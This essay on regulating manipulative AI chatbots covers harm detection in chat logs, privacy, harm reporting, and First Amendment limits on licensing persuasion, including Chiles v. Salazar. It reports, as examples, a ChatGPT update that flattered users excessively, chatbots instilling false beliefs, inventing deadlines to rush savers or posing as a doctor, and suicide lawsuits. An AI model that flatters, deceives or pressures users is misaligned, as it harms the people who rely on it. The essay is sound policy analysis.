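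Older research suggests some caution about using software to look for harm in ordinary writing. Chen, Faviez and colleagues (2018), in *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*, searched 21 million posts on French patient forums and examined those about methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit disorder. The software found plausible side effects and evidence that some people were misusing the drug. But it scored only 0.57 on a scale where 1 would mean it had found every side effect and raised no false alarms. Current language models are much better at interpreting text, but detecting manipulation is harder, because a manipulated user won't write "I have been manipulated" the way a patient writes "I can't sleep".

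Screening for rare harms also produces many false alarms. Suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis, as in OpenAI's estimate, and that a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 665 people correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake. That may be acceptable if the company only wants to compare two versions of a chatbot, since the errors should affect both about equally, but it would be intolerable if police visited everyone who was flagged.

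The logs are probably best used to compare randomly assigned versions, as in the earlier example of the companion chatbot that says goodnight. The company would have to choose its measures carefully, because manipulative cues predicted persuasion poorly in Google DeepMind's experiments.

### The privacy objection

Searching conversations for signs of mental illness could make users confide less, as could inspections by a licensing regulator. The users with the most to hide might also be those in most danger. Companies could use the software that does this searching to find lonely customers and sell to them. Stored conversations can end up in court. In 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve even conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers wanted evidence for a copyright case.

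These objections are strongest against a central government archive of conversations, and regulators don't need one. In the FDA's Sentinel system, insurers and health care organisations keep their own patient records, run the agency's queries on them and send back summary results. A chatbot regulator could likewise specify what to count, and the company would run the search on its own computers and send back only the totals. The law could forbid the company to use the results for advertising, limit how long it keeps the conversations, and prevent it from publishing figures for groups so small that someone could identify a member.

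The regulator would still have to check that the company was counting honestly. Inspectors could test the software on invented conversations with known problems, and on real ones that users had agreed to share. A panel of several thousand volunteers could also let researchers link the volunteers' conversations to their answers to regular questions about money, sleep and relationships. This would help show what happened after the chat, which logs don't record. The volunteers would differ from ordinary users, but the panel could reveal harms that nobody had thought to search for. Searches of company logs would still miss anyone who runs an open-weight model at home.

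### When the harmed person doesn't know

Spontaneous reporting works for AI when the fault is obvious. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. The company's tests had looked good, partly because people who tried the new version liked it. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A slightly less flattering version might have stayed in use, because people enjoy mild flattery and seldom complain about it.

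Anthropic's study similarly found that users rated conversations with the potential to distort their judgement more highly than ordinary ones. The ratings fell when people appeared to have acted on the chatbot's influence, but not when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. People who adopt a false belief think the chatbot told them the truth, so they have no reason to report it.

Doctors often oversee a patient's use of a drug and may recognise harm that the patient has missed. Chatbot users usually have no such oversight, so somebody else would have to report the harm. Relatives are the most likely to notice that a person has changed, as parents did in the cases behind the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, but by then the damage may be severe. A bank can see an unusual transfer without knowing that a chatbot suggested it. Banks and therapists could ask whether an AI was involved,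 and a regulator could give them a simple form for reporting the answer.

Regulators could also test chatbots themselves, as financial authorities do with banks when they send mystery shoppers to find out what advice customers get. Investigators could pose as a recently bereaved saver or a lonely teenager and talk to a chatbot for several weeks. This would reveal manipulation without requiring a victim to recognise it or anyone to read real users' conversations. But it would miss a company that treated particular groups of real customers differently.

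Often only the company can find out which users a faulty version misled. People usually can't tell when a hacker has copied their records either, so data-breach laws make the company that lost the records inform them. A similar rule could require a company that discovers manipulation to write to the affected users, explain which claims were false and offer to reverse any purchase. The widower would then learn that his deadline was invented, perhaps in time to move his pension back.

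Such a rule would give firms a reason not to look for harm, so it would need to come with a duty to search and penalties for not searching. It would also help voters less than customers. If a campaign told voters after an election that its bot had lied to them, they couldn't change their votes.

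## Free speech limits on licensing persuasion

The most direct way to copy psychotherapy regulation would be to require a licence for any AI system that persuades people to change their beliefs or behaviour. In the United States, that rule is also the most likely to fail in court, because the First Amendment protects persuasion from government restriction as strongly as it protects other speech. In March 2026 the Supreme Court also limited what a state may forbid a licensed therapist to say, so therapy law now offers less support for rules on AI.

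### The counsellor who sued Colorado

In 2019 Colorado banned licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors. The law defined this as any attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, but expressly allowed counsellors to support young people who were exploring their identity or undergoing gender transition. Anyone could complain to a regulatory board, and a counsellor who broke the law risked a fine, probation or the loss of their licence.

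Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, has some young clients who want to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at ease with their bodies. She treats them only by talking. She accepted that the state could ban physical methods such as electric shocks, but asked a federal court to stop it from applying the law to her conversations. Two courts refused because they held that the law regulated a treatment and affected speech incidentally, so the state needed only a rational reason for it.

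The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion distinguishes content-based laws, which restrict speech on a particular subject, from viewpoint-based laws, which allow one opinion on a subject and forbid the opposite one. A content-based law normally faces "strict scrutiny", which means that the state must prove the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. A viewpoint-based law is a more serious First Amendment problem. Colorado's law was viewpoint-based because it let Chiles help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. Colorado argued that therapy is conduct, but Gorsuch replied that speech doesn't become conduct just because a state calls it treatment.

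In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court had already refused to recognise "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or cheap abortions, and it defended this as a rule about professional speech. The Court accepted two narrower exceptions, under which a state may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech and may regulate conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech. The second exception allows a state to require surgeons to explain the risks of an operation, for example, because operating without consent would be an assault.

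The second exception did not help Colorado, because Chiles performs no operation. It would help a state even less in regulating a persuasive chatbot, which only produces words.

### What a state may still regulate

The Supreme Court told the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny to Colorado's law but did not strike it down, though SCOTUSblog reports that the justices strongly hinted the ban would fail. Skinner-Thompson (2026), a law professor who filed briefs supporting Colorado, thinks the medical evidence might still persuade a lower court.

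Entry requirements also seem to survive. Gorsuch describes licensing laws as traditionally concerned with a practitioner's qualifications, not her opinions. But an entry requirement also silences everyone without the licence. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld a Florida law that stopped an unlicensed health coach from selling dietary advice, reasoning that the law regulated conduct and affected speech only incidentally. That reasoning is harder to defend now that the Supreme Court has rejected it for a counsellor who only talks.

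Patients can still sue for malpractice, but they must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. Gorsuch thought this burden of proof left enough room for free speech. Fraud law also still applies, so a saver could sue if a chatbot invented a deadline to rush them into a bad investment.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but added that a law regulating therapists' speech without taking a side "would raise a different and more difficult question". Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought hardly any such laws exist, because a standard of care always takes sides. A state may stop a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less, and nobody expects it to allow that advice for the sake of balance. She warned that the ruling could make speech-only treatments "effectively unregulatable". The rules she thought at risk included one in Colorado's own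 code against exercising undue influence on a client, which is close to a ban on manipulation.

Jackson probably overstates the danger to that rule, since the rule applies whatever the therapist wants the client to do. Her point is stronger for a rule that a chatbot must not encourage suicide, because that rule forbids one view and allows the opposite. Minnesota used a similar law for people to prosecute William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse who had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. In 2014 the state's supreme court held that Minnesota could punish assisting a suicide but not encouraging or advising one. A rule for chatbots might survive strict scrutiny, especially if it protected children, but the state would have to prove its case with more than medical consensus.

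### How lower courts have applied the ruling

On 27 May 2026 the Tenth Circuit returned Chiles's case to the trial court (*Chiles v. Salazar*, 2026). Judge Hartz dissented because he thought the appeals court could probably have ended the case itself. He asked why Colorado lets clergy and other unlicensed people offer conversion therapy if it is so dangerous.

A company could use the same argument against a licence for persuasive AI. It would ask why a campaign needs permission to run a chatbot but not to hire a call centre that reads out the same script. The state could reply that AI out-persuaded expert humans in AISI's experiments. But this result shows only that AI persuades well, and a court would want evidence that it does more harm than human persuaders.

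Other bans on conversion therapy have faced setbacks in court since March. An appeals court revived a challenge to local bans in and around Kansas City (Gryboski, 2026, *Appeals court overturns ruling in favor of 'conversion therapy' ban*). A judge in Washington state partly reopened a therapist's case (Law360, *Case Challenging Ban On 'Conversion Therapy' Reopened*). In July a federal court ordered Michigan to stop enforcing its 2023 law (Lombardo, 2026, *‘Free speech’*). An appeals court had sided with that law's challengers in December 2025, before the Supreme Court ruled.

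Businesses have also begun to cite the decision. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes a suit by RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. New York restricts such software because it can help landlords fix prices. RealPage argues that its recommendations are advice and therefore speech, while the state replies that price-fixing is illegal conduct. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Colorado law against discrimination by AI on similar free speech grounds, but the state repealed the disputed provisions in May. No court had accepted either company's argument by mid-July.

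Before the ruling, AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy* suggested that the case could show how to challenge Illinois's ban. Nobody appears to have brought such a challenge yet. Illinois would have a stronger defence than Colorado, because its ban applies to AI therapy whatever opinions the chatbot expresses. But the ban is still content-based, since it covers only conversations about mental health. Its exemptions for religious counselling and peer support would also raise Judge Hartz's question.

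### Permission before speaking

Licensing is also a problem because it requires people to get permission before they speak. American courts call this a prior restraint and distrust it more than punishment after the speech. An official can block speech that no jury would punish, and a delay can do as much damage as a refusal when the speech is about a vote the following week.

The Supreme Court has rejected several laws that required people to get a licence or permit before trying to persuade others. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), it overturned the punishment of a union leader who had not obtained the organiser's card Texas required before urging workers to join. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a rule that professional fundraisers had to wait for a licence, because the state could delay its decision indefinitely. In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton*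 (2002), it rejected an Ohio village's permit requirement for people who went door to door promoting a cause, even though the permit was free and the village apparently issued it routinely. A compulsory licence for canvassing bots would have to overcome all three decisions.

The Court allowed film licensing only under strict conditions, which it set in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban and carry the burden of proof, and the court had to rule promptly. In drug approval, by contrast, the company carries the burden of proof and the review takes months. A legislature that copied drug approval for political chatbots would therefore adopt the features that courts object to most.

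Commercial persuasion gets less free speech protection. Federal law requires many people who give personal investment advice for a fee to register. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court interpreted that requirement to exclude newsletters that give everyone the same advice. An AI adviser that tailors its recommendations to each saver's finances is more like the registered professional than the newsletter, so licensing the firm behind it may well be lawful. This is one of the few areas where there is a good American precedent for licensing persuasive AI.

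### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

These protections apply only if the First Amendment covers what a chatbot says. The main ruling comes from Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide. *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (Akin Gump, 2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025 to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. The company had compared its chatbots to video games and other protected media, but Conway wrote that it had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" and that she was "not prepared to hold" that they were.

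Conway said only that she would not decide the speech question in the company's favour at that stage, so Courthouse News went too far in reporting a finding that large language models are not speech. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", as Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* notes. The January 2026 settlement ended the case before an appeals court could consider the question.

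On its case page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the free speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory and argues that courts have long extended the First Amendment to new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. They have a good point, because the First Amendment applies if a person with rights is speaking or listening through a chatbot, even if the chatbot itself has none.

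Who that person is depends on the system. If a campaign instructs a bot to argue for a tax cut, the conversation is the campaign's political speech, much like a leaflet. A developer has a weaker claim. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to display as expression, and a developer likewise chooses what its model should and shouldn't say. But nobody at Character.AI chose the sentences that Garcia's son read, and Justice Barrett doubted in *Moody* whether the First Amendment protects choices that a company has handed over to an AI.

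Users have a free speech claim as listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. People may therefore seek out persuasion that the government considers harmful. This right helps a user who wants to argue with a political chatbot, but it gives much less help to a company that hides its purpose, because the user has not chosen to hear a sales pitch.

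### Which rules are most exposed

Rules on political content are the most likely to fail, even when they target lies. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals. Under the main opinion, a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material. A requirement that canvassing bots be accurate would face the same objection.

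Rules on manipulative methods are more likely to survive a free speech challenge in commerce, where the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading claims. Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI (APR, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor*, 2026) is fairly safe from such a challenge because the state can object to misleading claims without objecting to any opinion the chatbots expressed.

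Pressure without lies is harder to regulate than deception, but the Court has sometimes let states do so. In *Ohralik* (1978), it upheld the punishment of a lawyer who signed up an 18-year-old client in her hospital bed after a car crash. The state did not have to prove that he had harmed her, because selling face to face to someone in that condition easily leads to abuse. But in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court struck down Florida's ban on accountants making personal sales pitches to businesses, because the state had no evidence that the pitches caused harm. A ban on chatbots pressing recently bereaved people to invest therefore has a better chance of being upheld than a general ban on emotional appeals. The state would still need evidence, and Google DeepMind's mixed results on manipulative cues would help a company challenge the ban.

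A testing duty is more likely to survive a free speech challenge if it requires measurements instead of opinions. In August 2024 an appeals court blocked a California rule that made online companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, because it forced them to give opinions on controversial matters and act as censors. A duty to measure how many savers move their money after talking to a chatbot would be easier to defend. The legal risk rises again if the company can't release the product until an official approves the results. Florida's attorney general has sought something close to that, asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a strategy to copy and lawmakers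 ideas for new statutes, whether or not it succeeds.

A short, factual disclosure is fairly likely to survive a free speech challenge. In *Riley*, the Court indicated that a state could require a paid fundraiser to disclose that he was a professional, and a label saying "this is an AI" is similar. A label that warns of psychological harm is more vulnerable because companies can dispute the science. The trade group NetChoice is challenging mental health warnings on social media in several states, and a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, as Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports. Long notices can also fail. In *NIFLA*, the Court rejected a 29-word statement that unlicensed clinics had to display in their advertising in as many as 13 languages.

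Harm reporting is the least open to a free speech challenge, because requiring a company to report suicidal crises to a regulator doesn't restrict what its chatbot can say. The wording of the requirement still matters. In September 2024 an appeals court blocked a California requirement that social networks report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. Counting deaths and users in crisis involves much less political judgement than defining those categories.

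Rules for children stand a better chance in court. In June 2026 an appeals court ruled in favour of an Ohio law that restricts minors' use of social media, a decision that Masnick and Gellis' site Techdirt blames on moral panic. A California judge also refused to block a law on algorithmic feeds for children, and told the companies that algorithms predicting what a user will find interesting are not protected speech (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). If other courts agree, states may have more freedom to regulate how a companion chatbot keeps children talking than what it tells them.

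### What European law allows

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, also protects free expression, but it allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society to protect health or the rights of others. Courts ask whether a restriction is proportionate to its purpose, a test that governments pass much more often than American strict scrutiny. The article also expressly permits states to license broadcasters and cinemas.

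Several European countries have therefore been able to ban conversion therapy, including therapy that consists only of talking. France has punished it with up to two years in prison since 2022. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio. The European Court of Human Rights upheld that ban by 9 votes to 8 in 2013, after an animal rights group tried to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates. The majority accepted that a general rule could stop wealthy groups from buying political influence, and noted that the group could still use other media.

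A European government could probably defend a licence for companion chatbots or AI investment advisers on similar grounds. A licence for political chatbots would be riskier, because the British ban treated all parties alike and required no official to judge anyone's message. Europe's greater freedom to regulate also has drawbacks. When new EU rules on transparency and targeting in political advertising took effect in October 2025, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements there, and small parties lost a cheap way to reach voters.

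### A licensing authority with opinions

The political objection to licensing persuasion is that the licensing authority would favour the views of whoever controls it. Gorsuch argues that when the American Psychiatric Association still classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, the rule Colorado proposed would have let a state punish counsellors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

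The same protection therefore protects speech on opposing sides. Kagan points out that a law against affirming a young person's gender identity would fail for the same reason as Colorado's. Legal Theory Blog's *Marcus on Healthcare Speech After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) introduces a paper by the law professor Nancy Marcus on what the decision means for speech about abortion and care for LGBTQ patients. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, a critic named Branum warns that if chatbots' output had no protection, a government could order them to recognise only two genders.

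Neutral criteria, an independent regulator and court review are worthwhile safeguards against such abuse, but each has failed in practice or could easily fail. Supporters of licensing therefore can't rely on them to prevent it.

Criteria can sound neutral and still favour one side. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only politically neutral language models, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must avoid. It covers only government purchases, but a licensing authority could adopt the same definition of neutrality. Even a criterion chosen in good faith may affect parties unequally. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' election experiments made more false claims when arguing for right-wing candidates, so a strict accuracy rule would have blocked more right-wing bots. Supporters of those candidates would hardly have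 accepted the rule as impartial.

The legal independence of Hungary's Media Council didn't protect Klubrádió, a radio station that often criticised the government. The governing party had nominated all the council's members. In 2020 the council refused to renew the station's licence because the station had repeatedly broken rules such as deadlines for filing data. A Hungarian court upheld the decision, and Klubrádió lost its frequency in February 2021. The European Commission didn't take Hungary to the EU's highest court over the case until 2022.

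Courts also need a decision to review, and a regulator can sometimes get its way with only a threat. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, who chairs the agency that licenses American broadcasters, suggested that stations could face consequences over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours and restored it less than a week later. No station had lost its licence, so there was no licensing decision to appeal. An AI company that needed a licence to operate would have a similar reason to make its chatbot avoid subjects that annoyed the government, and its users might never notice.

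These examples don't count equally against every licence. A regulator that checks whether an AI adviser puts savers into suitable funds has fewer opportunities to help a political party, and a company harmed by its decision can usually wait for an appeal. But if a campaign is refused a licence in October, an appeal comes too late for a November election. The conditions in *Freedman* would shorten the wait by forcing the authority to justify a ban in court within days, but that would leave it no time to run the trials needed to find out whether the bot did any harm.
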